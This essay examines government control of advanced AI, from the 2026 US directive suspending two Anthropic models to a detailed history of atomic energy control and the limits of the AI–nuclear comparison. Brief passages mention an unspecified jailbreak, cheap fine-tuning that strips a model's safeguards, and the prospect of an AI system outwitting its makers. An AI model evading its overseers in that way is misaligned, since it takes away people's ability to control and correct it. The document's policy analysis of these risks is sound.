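# Government control of advanced AI and the case for democratic oversight

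## What would it mean for a government to control advanced AI?

Government control of advanced AI means a state's power to decide who builds the most capable AI systems, what they are used for and who gets access to them. It ranges from agreements that let officials test a model before it goes on sale to the state buying AI companies outright. For a long time, mostly AI safety researchers and defence planners discussed the subject. It entered ordinary politics in 2026, when the US government fell out with Anthropic, a leading AI company, over military uses of its models, and a few months later ordered the company to cut off every foreign user of its two most advanced models.

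### What there is to control

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A single model can draft letters, write software and find security holes in other people's software. The companies that make these models, called frontier developers, train them by having computers process enormous quantities of text, code and other data, adjusting billions of numbers until the model's output is good. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A developer that publishes its weights cannot recall them.

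Training takes compute, the chips and data centres on which models learn and run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, in data centres with 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Developers use much of their compute on work that never goes into a product. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the final training run for a released model as the last step of a long process, which includes running experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never releases. A government that monitored only the final runs would miss most of this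 work.

A state that seized a company's chips and weights would still have to persuade the researchers to stay, and other companies compete hard to hire them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hand-delivered soup to researchers he wanted to hire and made them very large pay offers.

Few companies can pay for all this. By Epoch AI's count, the five with the most compute are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all American or American-owned. Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were in the top tier of Arena, a model leaderboard, in March 2026, with the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek a little behind, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). State of AI places Moonshot AI and Zhipu among the Chinese developers closest to the frontier. Most of the competitive Chinese releases are open-weight, so anyone can download them. An order from the US government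 binds the five companies with the most compute, but it cannot withdraw Chinese models that people have already downloaded.

### Ownership, direction and release authority

"Control" can mean several powers, which different people can hold. Ownership is the right to a company's profits and to vote for its board. Direction is the power to decide which models the company trains, for which customers, and under which rules of use. Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model is released outside the company that trained it. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that talk of "nationalisation" hides these differences, and that who has custody of the models and the final say over them matters more than who owns the shares.

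On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched a model called Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduced.

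The government had exercised release authority without ownership, taking a commercial product off the market without buying shares or appointing a director. This power is limited, because such an order can stop a release but cannot make a company train something it does not want to train. The earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about direction. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits.

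A government can exert a lot of control over AI companies without owning them, as China does. Beijing registers models, buys AI services, allocates compute and issues administrative guidance. The Cairo Review argues that these tools leave it little need to take over its leading developers, and that it has some reason not to, since a takeover could drive out the engineers. The US government, by contrast, owns 10% of the chipmaker Intel, which gives it some say and a share of the profits but doesn't let it run the company. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* mentions this stake as a model that officials have considered for AI companies.

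### From voluntary testing to full nationalisation

The mildest arrangement is voluntary cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests models that developers choose to submit. A section of President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly rules out using that section to create a mandatory licence. In September six companies signed a joint safety commitment at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it.

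Reporting duties go a step further by requiring a company to tell the state what it is doing, though the company doesn't need permission to do it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to give the government safety-test results and information about large computing clusters.

Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority approves it. AI developers disagree about whether an authority should be able to veto a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI proposes an evaluator that could not block a release, which would leave that decision with the developer. Anthropic proposes a regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests.

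Under priority access, the government can put its orders ahead of a contractor's other customers, as the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows. *A short history of US nationalization and what it means for AI* (TBPN Digest, 2026) describes this as control without equity. Part ownership means the state buys or receives shares. A national project is a single programme, run or directed by one government, that develops a country's most advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a version in which the US government races to build such systems and to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide, and rejects it as too dangerous. The companies might survive as contractors within the project. Full nationalisation transfers the company or its assets to the state, much as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of fissile material.

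These arrangements run roughly in order of how much the state takes on, but taking on more does not always give the state more authority over releases. For example, a licensing agency can stop a release without owning anything, even though a minority stake usually would not give the state that power.

| Arrangement | Who owns the company | Who decides on release | Who can remove the decision-maker |
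|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation | Private shareholders | The company | Its board |
| Reporting duties | Private shareholders | The company | Its board |
| Licensing | Private shareholders | The company, but only with a public authority's approval | The board for the company's head; for the regulator, whoever the law names |
| Priority access | Private shareholders | The company, once it has met the state's orders | Its board |
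| Part ownership | Private shareholders and the state | The company, unless the state's shares carry a veto | The board, in whose election the state may vote |
| National project | The state, or contractors under its direction | The head of the project | In the United States, normally the president |
| Full nationalisation | The state | The head of the state company or agency | The president, or whoever the founding law names |

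Control by a company's board can mean very different things. At many technology companies, the founders hold shares with extra votes, which can prevent outside investors from dismissing them. Anthropic has a trust of five members with no financial interest in the company. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the trust's rights grow over time until it elects a majority of the board. Voters and legislators have no say in either arrangement.

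### Soft nationalisation

Most of what has happened since 2024 falls in the middle of this range, in a process that Cheng and Katzke had already named in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). They expected the US government to take more control over private companies, one policy at a time, until the line between regulation and nationalisation blurred. They were responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who had forecast that Washington would gather frontier research into a "Manhattan Project for AI".

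Cheng and Katzke expect the US government to intervene in AI as security worries mount. Private American companies lead the field, the technology will matter for military power, and the government treats its military and technological lead as something it must not lose. They list thirteen sets of levers, each running from light to heavy control. For compute, the government might first make companies report their chips, then cap what any one project may use, then allocate compute centrally, and finally own the clusters. For shares, it could take a stake of 10 to 25%, a "golden share" with a veto over major decisions, a majority holding, as at General Motors in 2009, or complete ownership, as with the railway company Conrail in 1976.

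There are three reasons to expect ownership to come last. Officials would fear that a takeover would remove the competition they credit for the American lead. Shareholders and courts would resist, because Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars in 2024 and their AI work was built into everything else they sold. And the government could probably get what it wants without ownership, because it cares far more about particular uses, such as cyberattack and weapons development, than about the rest of the business. Only one of the paper's three illustrative scenarios ends with the state buying a company outright, and that company is a biotech startup. None of them covers the harder case of a firm worth a trillion dollars.

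In the discussion beneath the paper, a reader named Akash challenged this weak point. He argued that the obstacles to full nationalisation apply to a government that regards AI as a normal technology. A government that came to believe in superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, would find ways around the legal obstacles and concerns about share prices. The reply was that ownership and control are different things, and that even if officials did become that alarmed, they would spend some years trying weaker measures first. It seems right that weaker measures would come first, but that does not settle how far the government would eventually go.

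The forecast has held up well in outline. The Trump administration came to office promising to free AI from regulation, but by May 2026 it was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The June order and the directive to Anthropic followed, and at the end of June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. All these companies stayed in private hands. The Cairo Review judged soft nationalisation to be "already underway".

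The details fit less well. Cheng and Katzke pictured a government choosing packages of measures to suit its security needs, but officials, cloud providers and developers appear to have improvised in June. They also argued that Washington would not slow frontier development without an international agreement that included China. Critics complained that the June measures slowed American companies but not their Chinese rivals, though the measures held back releases and did not forbid training. Control has not tightened steadily, either. The Commerce Department withdrew its directive after eighteen days, and the September commitment was voluntary.

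### Control by whom?

Government control of AI is not necessarily democratic. Democratic oversight means control through public laws, and through bodies that answer to elected legislatures and courts. Companies and officials are accountable if they have a duty to explain their decisions to a body that can question them and impose consequences. A company that publishes a safety report has explained something, but it is not accountable if nobody can question or penalise it.

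Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered", after consulting White House and other officials. The order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). 高 (Gao Ya, 2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that government officials approved would-be users of GPT-5.6 one by one. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and called for public rules made by Congress. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because a company cannot refuse once the White House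 decides that its model threatens national security.

A government can also control AI by statute. The EU's AI Act gives the European AI Office power to demand information from developers and evaluate their models, and RUSI contrasts these published powers with an American threshold that outsiders cannot see. An agency under such a law answers to the legislature that wrote it and to courts that can check whether the agency stayed within the law. By contrast, a president's staff answer to the president, who faces voters at most once more and can change policy by signing an order, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's 2023 order within days of taking office. The difference is partly one of degree, because the president is elected and Congress wrote the export-control powers behind the June directive, though it left officials a great deal of discretion in using them. Anthropic objected to that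 discretion, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

The main dispute is between people who agree that a few executives should not make decisions about advanced AI alone. One camp holds that advanced AI is strategically decisive, comparable to nuclear weapons, and that the state should therefore control or own the companies that build it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls it a weapon of mass destruction that cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. The other camp would keep the companies private but bind them by new laws, under institutions that answer to legislatures and courts, because it distrusts an unchecked government with this technology as much as an unchecked company. Some people reject both approaches, including Adam Thierer in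 R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

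## How did the United States bring atomic energy under government control?

Both camps look back to the 1940s, when the United States brought atomic energy under government control in two steps. First, the army built the bomb in secret during the Second World War, in the programme people mean when they call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Then, in 1946, Congress transferred control from the army to a civilian agency that owned all the bomb material in the country, and set up a committee of its own members to oversee that agency.

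### An army project run through contractors

Physicists began the American work on atomic energy. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany seemed to be pursuing them, and for nearly three years university scientists led the American research. But they lacked the fissile material that an atomic bomb needs. This is either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, or plutonium, which is made in nuclear reactors. Producing enough of either required factories that no university could build.

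In the summer of 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took over most of the work, because it knew how to run large construction jobs and the army could keep them secret. Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command in September. He answered to a committee with members from the army, the navy and the government's wartime research office. The scientists who had dominated the effort now had a supporting role in a building programme, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official Energy Department history (Gosling, 2010).

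Groves relied on private companies to build and run the plants. He appealed to the patriotism of the chemical firm DuPont. Its managers said that mass production of plutonium was possible by 1945 at the earliest, and unlikely even then, but they took the job. The Chicago physicists working on the process were disappointed to have to hand it over. Nobody knew which method of making fissile material would succeed, so Groves pursued several at once and moved them straight to full-scale production, mostly without pilot plants.

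The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, just under 1% of US spending on the war. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that about 80% of this went on plants for fissile material and 4% on Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but turnover was high, and the construction site at Hanford, in Washington State, lost a fifth of its workers in an average month. Wellerstein estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb at some point during the war.

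Congress funded the atomic project knowing almost nothing about it. The War Department took the money from the Corps of Engineers budget and from a general fund called "Expediting Production", and told a House subcommittee in closed session that the large sums were for a secret project. The Speaker and a few other leaders had heard more. By February 1945 members of Congress were pressing for more information, as the under secretary of war, Robert Patterson, reported in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). The department had refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit Hanford, and Congressman Engel, who sat on the subcommittee for army spending, was threatening to demand an investigation. About two weeks earlier Patterson had told a different House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, and had declined to answer several other questions. When he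 met Engel, he described the project in general terms as the department's most secret and most important, and said that he did not know its nature. He advised the secretary to show Engel a rough list of what the army had spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

Less than two months later, Truman became president and took charge of the project that had turned his committee away. The project's secrecy had not been perfect. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that security officers opened more than 1,500 leak investigations. It also traces the hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress in later secret programmes back to this project.

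The wartime case for the arrangement was strong. It produced a bomb less than three years after Groves's appointment, and the fear of a German bomb was sincere. That fear was mistaken, because German scientists had made little progress, but the Allies did not establish this until late in the war. By then, hardly anyone outside the project knew enough to ask whether it should continue.

### The fight over who would run it

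When the bombing of Hiroshima made the bomb project public on 6 August 1945, the War Department had almost finished a bill to govern atomic energy in peacetime. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October with Truman's support. It would have created a nine-member commission with broad powers over research, materials and production. The department's lawyers wanted experts to run atomic energy with as little political interference as possible, and their draft limited the president's power to dismiss the commissioners. The commissioners would have worked only part-time, and serving military officers could have held the two posts that ran daily operations under them.

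Many of the project's own scientists, especially in Chicago and at the Oak Ridge uranium plants in Tennessee, objected to the May-Johnson bill. They had put up with military control during the war and wanted to exchange research freely after it. They were also alarmed by the bill's penalties for security breaches, which ran up to ten years in prison. Others disagreed. Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos, had some misgivings but thought the bill acceptable. The bill stalled in the Senate while members argued over which committee should take it. Some senators feared that sending it to the Military Affairs Committee would mark atomic energy as only a weapon. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, won approval for a special committee and then became its chair. Truman dropped his support for the bill before the end of November, which the American Physical Society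 credits to the scientists' campaign.

McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December and presented the choice as one between civilian and military control. This was a good slogan but only partly fair, because the May-Johnson commission was also formally civilian. In practice, the bills differed over who would have the time and authority to run atomic energy. McMahon wanted five full-time commissioners, with no exemption allowing serving officers to be appointed, and he wanted the commission to keep the finished weapons. Groves opposed him on these points and called the bill's security provisions weak.

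In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Groves told McMahon's committee in closed session that a British physicist had passed information about the project to Soviet agents. Congress then changed the bill's section on the "dissemination" of information into one on its "control", and added a committee through which the armed forces could challenge the commission. The scientists had fought an earlier bill that included ten-year prison sentences, but the bill that passed in its place allowed the death penalty, if a jury recommended it, for giving away atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States.

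### What the 1946 Act did

Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August, and it took effect on 1 January 1947. Its central provision made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissile material in the country, with compensation for private owners. Laboratories could borrow the material, but not enough for a bomb. The commission also became the sole owner of the plants that made fissile material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. It could hire companies to operate its plants, as Groves had done. Private firms could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell the ore.

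James Newman, who helped draft the law, called the result an "island of socialism in the midst of a free-enterprise economy". The nationalisation was easy compared with others because the government had already paid for the large plants, which left little private industry to seize and few shareholders to object.

The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent. Their five-year terms ended in different years, and he could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He had far more power over weapons. The commission could make bombs only with his express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year, and he alone could order it to hand them to the armed forces. If the military representatives objected to a commission decision, they could appeal to the secretaries of war and the navy, and through them to the president.

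The Act also controlled information. It created a category called restricted data, which covered everything about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. Restricted data was secret from the start, without an official having to classify it as with ordinary secrets, even if a private scientist had worked it out alone. It stayed secret until the commission decided that publication would do no harm. Anyone who needed access to it for work under the commission first had to pass an FBI investigation of their "character, associations, and loyalty". The Act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissile material, again with compensation.

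Congress set several checks on these powers. Courts could review the commission's actions under the same law that applied to other agencies, and an owner dissatisfied with the compensation offered could take half of it and sue for more. The commission had to report to Congress every January and July. Before the commission could license any industrial use of atomic energy, Congress had to receive a report on the likely social, economic and international effects, and then have ninety days in session to consider it.

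The most important check was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five allowed from the same party in each house. It could subpoena witnesses, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested it as a model for overseeing the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, written in response, describes the joint committee as one of the most powerful in the history of Congress. It had sole jurisdiction over atomic bills and jealously guarded restricted data that other committees could not see.

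That made the commission answerable to legislators who understood the subject, a great improvement on Patterson's list of roads and houses. It also meant that more than 500 legislators had to trust the 18 who knew what was going on. Those 18 were enthusiasts who pushed the commission to do more. The Congressional Research Service quotes an observer who credited them with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, saving the first nuclear submarine from the Navy's opposition, and nearly all progress in civilian nuclear power.

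### The plan for international ownership

Congress left room for international control by providing in the 1946 Act that any international agreement it approved would override conflicting provisions. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led the government's wartime research, had warned in September 1944 that the American lead would last three or four years at most, and that only international agreements could prevent a secret arms race. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, largely Oppenheimer's work, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license and inspect the rest. Bernard Baruch, a veteran adviser to presidents, presented a version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added fixed penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them, two matters deliberately left out of the report. The Soviet Union, which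 had no bomb, refused to give up its veto and wanted a ban on atomic weapons before any system of control. The United States wanted the controls first and would give up its bombs only in stages as they came into force. According to Gosling, neither side moved in six months of debate. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan was dead. The veto made agreement harder, but the talks would probably have failed even with a compromise on it, because each government wanted the other to disarm or submit to inspection first.

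### From monopoly to licences

The strict government monopoly lasted eight years at home. President Eisenhower wanted a civilian nuclear industry, partly to help justify what the government was spending on weapons, but the 1946 Act prevented companies from seeing the relevant data, patenting much of what they invented, or owning the plants that made the fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, *Public Law 703*, opened restricted data to private firms and let them build and run reactors under licence, subject to construction permits, public hearings and court review. Companies still feared that an accident could ruin them, so Congress capped their liability in 1957. The industry grew under private ownership, with the public carrying part of the risk.

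The commission now had the conflicting jobs of getting a nuclear industry going and making it safe without burdening it so heavily that it failed. During the 1960s a growing number of critics argued that the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants were too lax. Its forecasts also reflected its role as a promoter of the industry. In 1973, shortly before orders for reactors fell sharply, it predicted that the country would need a thousand of them by the end of the century.

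By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote and regulate it. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act that October. The act gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened on 19 January 1975, and research and promotion to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress abolished the Joint Committee, also in 1977. The government kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons. More than two-thirds of the department's recent budgets have gone to the legacy of those weapons, including maintaining the stockpile and cleaning up old sites, according to the Department of Energy (2025).

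### What the system prevented and what it hid

No American company or general has ever had a nuclear weapon to use at will. From Eisenhower's time, the armed forces held nearly all of the bombs in place of the civilian agency. But they could not use them without authority from the president, given directly or by delegation, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The arrangement's clearest success is that it kept decisions about use with elected officials.

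Weapons remained a priority under civilian control. David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, wanted to develop nuclear power, but Truman told him in 1948 to "get down to the business of producing atomic weapons".

The secrecy rules did not stop other countries from building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from its spies. Britain had sent scientists to every site of the Manhattan Project, but the 1946 Act cut it off despite a wartime agreement to share information, and it built its own. Congress had not known about the agreement. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that he would never have passed the Act if he had seen the agreement. Britain might well have wanted its own bomb anyway, but secrecy within the American government led Congress to unknowingly break a promise to an ally.

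People who lived and worked near the programme suffered greater harm. The second test at Bikini Atoll, in July 1946, had shown the danger of radioactive fallout. The commission still tested weapons in the open air in the Pacific and in Nevada, where it was also responsible for judging whether its own tests were safe. In a 1949 operation called the Green Run, it released radioactive iodine and xenon near Hanford, contaminating half a million acres that included three small towns. From 1947 to 1966 it was the only legal buyer of American uranium, yet it denied any duty to protect the miners, on the grounds that the government did not dig the ore itself. Congress voted in 1990 to compensate miners and people downwind of the Nevada tests, long after many of them had fallen ill. A federal inquiry concluded in 1995 that officials had failed to require ventilation in the mines or to warn the miners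 properly.

Some of the harm came from experiments on people who could not refuse or did not properly agree. In one commission study, researchers at the University of Nebraska fed radioactive iodine to 28 healthy infants through stomach tubes. In Oregon, researchers irradiated the testicles of 67 prisoners without adequate consent. Much of this record stayed out of public view until 1993, when President Clinton ordered a change of policy.

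Keeping bomb designs secret had a clear military purpose, but failing to tell miners about bad air had no obvious one. The Joint Committee had the legal right to know what the commission was doing and the power to force answers, but it wanted the programme to grow. Pressure for change came mostly from outside the group with security clearances, through local opposition, environmental campaigns and a new environmental law that forced the commission in 1970 to publish the expected effects of a nuclear test in Colorado.

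Members of that circle could be punished for disagreeing. Oppenheimer chaired the commission's scientific advisory committee, which in 1949 advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal agreed with him. Truman overruled them in January 1950, Lilienthal left the next month, and Oppenheimer's term on the committee ended in 1952. Two years later, after a closed hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was part of the case against him, the commission revoked his security clearance. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the Department of Energy annulled that decision after finding that the commission had broken its own rules.

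## How far does the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons hold?

People who want the state to take charge of advanced AI often argue that frontier AI shares the features that led to state control of nuclear weapons, and so should be under state control too. US officials and advisers have also compared the two. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both as examples of a habit that she thinks is misdirecting AI policy.

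### What the argument needs

Many similarities between AI and nuclear weapons have no bearing on who should control them. For example, both came out of scientific breakthroughs, and both were very expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion, evidently in today's money, compared with more than $400 billion of capital investment in AI data centres.

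The scale of the possible harm and the size of the military advantage matter to the comparison because they give a state its reason to want control. Whether the state can get control depends on how scarce the inputs are, how easily others can copy the product, and whether inspectors can tell what people are doing with it. Control can also deprive people of a technology's civilian uses. That loss was small for the bomb, since no business or household had a use for one.

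These features only partly explain state control of the bomb. The takeover of 1946 was easy largely because the government already owned the plants, and private companies later built reactors under licence using much of the same physics and some of the same materials. The nuclear precedent therefore includes both a state monopoly on weapons and a licensing system for power stations, and anyone who compares AI to nuclear technology has to say which of the two it resembles.

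### Harm and military advantage

In March 1945, more than 300 American bombers set fire to Tokyo in a raid that killed over 100,000 people. In August, one aircraft destroyed Hiroshima with a single bomb, which left no doubt about what the weapon could do.

The worst harms from AI are still forecasts. In 2023 hundreds of leading figures in the field signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Gibbons lists biological weapons and cyberattacks on vital infrastructure among the routes to disaster that worry experts. But AI had not yet caused mass deaths when Klyman and Piliero compared it with nuclear weapons in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research to discuss the comparison. They described the catastrophic risks of nuclear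 weapons as certain and fairly well understood, and those of AI as uncertain, changing and spread across civilian and military life. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* suggests that nuclear winter is a closer parallel, in which the damage spreads through one global system after another.

A government may reasonably guard against a catastrophe that has never happened. The US Congress required licences for nuclear reactors long before any serious accident at an American power station. But how drastic the precautions should be depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause one.

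Some of the feared harm also has no nuclear counterpart. Iskander Rehman, in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* (2025), observes that nuclear security is essentially a matter of controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. With advanced AI, someone must also control a system that might outwit its makers. A government that took over an AI company might control the people better, but it would still have to work out how to control the system.

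The military comparison depends on what kind of advantage AI gives. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue that the value of a first nuclear weapon is binary, because even an old and crude one transforms a country's position. That is why the United States and Israel were willing to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. AI, like aircraft carriers or combustion engines, gains value by degrees as it performs better, and a country with the second-best model can still do a great deal with it. Kahn and Horowitz allow that a breakthrough to superintelligence might be an exception and give its creator a lasting lead, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the exception now deserves more attention than they gave it.

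Even then, rivals might not notice. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, and some senior officials still refused to believe that the monopoly was over. Rehman doubts that any comparable means of detection will exist for superintelligence, and expects people to recognise it gradually. He also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through an economy, so a country's ability to adopt them widely often matters more than being first. This weakens the argument for seizing the companies before some decisive date, because nobody may be able to identify that date.

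In 2026, the worry about military advantage was most concrete where it concerned cyberattacks, and the June order relied on the National Security Agency, which breaks codes and defends government networks. But hacking skill differs from a bomb in an important way, because whoever finds a software flaw can either exploit it or repair it. Gibbons is therefore right to count attacks on infrastructure among the dangers of releasing a powerful model, and the Federation of American Scientists is also right to list the discovery of software flaws among the lower-risk and risk-reducing uses of AI. A government that restricted access to a model with this skill would keep it from criminals, but also from the people who maintain hospital software. That could still be the right choice for a few weeks, while selected defenders fix the worst flaws, but it is harder to justify as a permanent arrangement.

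### Uranium, chips and copies

The core of a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium. In a paper for the same roundtable, Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, explains how this requirement helps the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect civilian nuclear programmes. The agency can define a "significant quantity" of either material largely from physics. Its inspectors can then account for all the relevant material inside a country and check that none has gone missing.

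Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. The American company Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Kahn and Horowitz nevertheless conclude that AI has no input that a government can reliably deny to others. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Panda adds that nobody can say how much compute makes a model dangerous, because data, training methods and system design also matter.

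Kahn and Horowitz have shown that chips give governments less control than plutonium does, but not that they give none. They accept that export controls give a country time before its rivals catch up. The early atomic monopoly did little more, since it ended in 1949. The case for using chips is also stronger because few developers have large quantities of them, and the five largest are American or American-owned. But a government can count chips, restrict their export and require companies to report large clusters without owning any developers.

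A more serious difference is that AI models can be copied. Spies helped the Soviet Union design its bomb, but it still had to build the plants to make the plutonium. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Klyman and Piliero point out that reactors, centrifuges and fuel are hard to move across a border unnoticed, while very little can be done about a model once its developer has released it openly. Users can also remove the model's safeguards cheaply by training it a little further on dangerous material.

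In 2024, many models one generation behind the best were free to download. The gap was still small in 2026, when the best Chinese models, most of them open-weight, were only a little behind the American ones. If the US government nationalised every American frontier developer, it would have a monopoly only on the capabilities that the free models lacked. That lead may matter a lot, particularly if the most dangerous abilities appear first in the leading models. But the free models would keep improving, so the government would have to keep advancing its own to maintain the lead.

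The same fact gives defenders of state control a fair point about security. If a thief can carry off the whole product, the few people with access to it need closer vetting than most technology companies give their staff. Panda considers the principle behind the military's Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons, sound for sensitive uses of AI, though the program has had lapses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from studying Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that important ideas would leak from an AI project even if it were as secure as Los Alamos. If so, guarding the weights would protect a particular model but leave rivals close behind.

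### What inspectors could check

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two activities that AI researchers who want nuclear-style inspection sometimes confuse. The IAEA monitors activity within a country to detect whether anyone is diverting material from a civilian nuclear programme. Arms control verification lets countries that have agreed to limits check each other's compliance. It can be very intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, or done entirely from a distance, as with the global network that monitors for nuclear tests.

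Verification would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Chips give off no radiation, and a data centre that runs a customer service model looks much like one that runs a dangerous model. However, Hatz describes a study in which Mauricio Baker examined the record of nuclear verification and concluded that the difficulties for AI could be reduced to a level that inspectors have handled before, if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods early. Panda and McKeon, who have experience with nuclear weapons issues, say that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political. The same may be true of AI, since inspection methods are useful only if governments are willing to let inspectors into their data centres.

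Verification matters less to the argument about state control at home than the IAEA's prominence in these debates suggests, because a government has legal authority over companies on its own territory and can send in inspectors whether or not it owns them. In the October 2026 podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

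### Civilian uses and private builders

Like AI, nuclear technology has civilian uses, but governments can separate these from military ones because a power station can run on fuel that is unsuitable for a bomb. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which partners receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. They find no such separation in AI. A system that helps chemists design a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and a program that writes a company's mass emails can write propaganda just as well.

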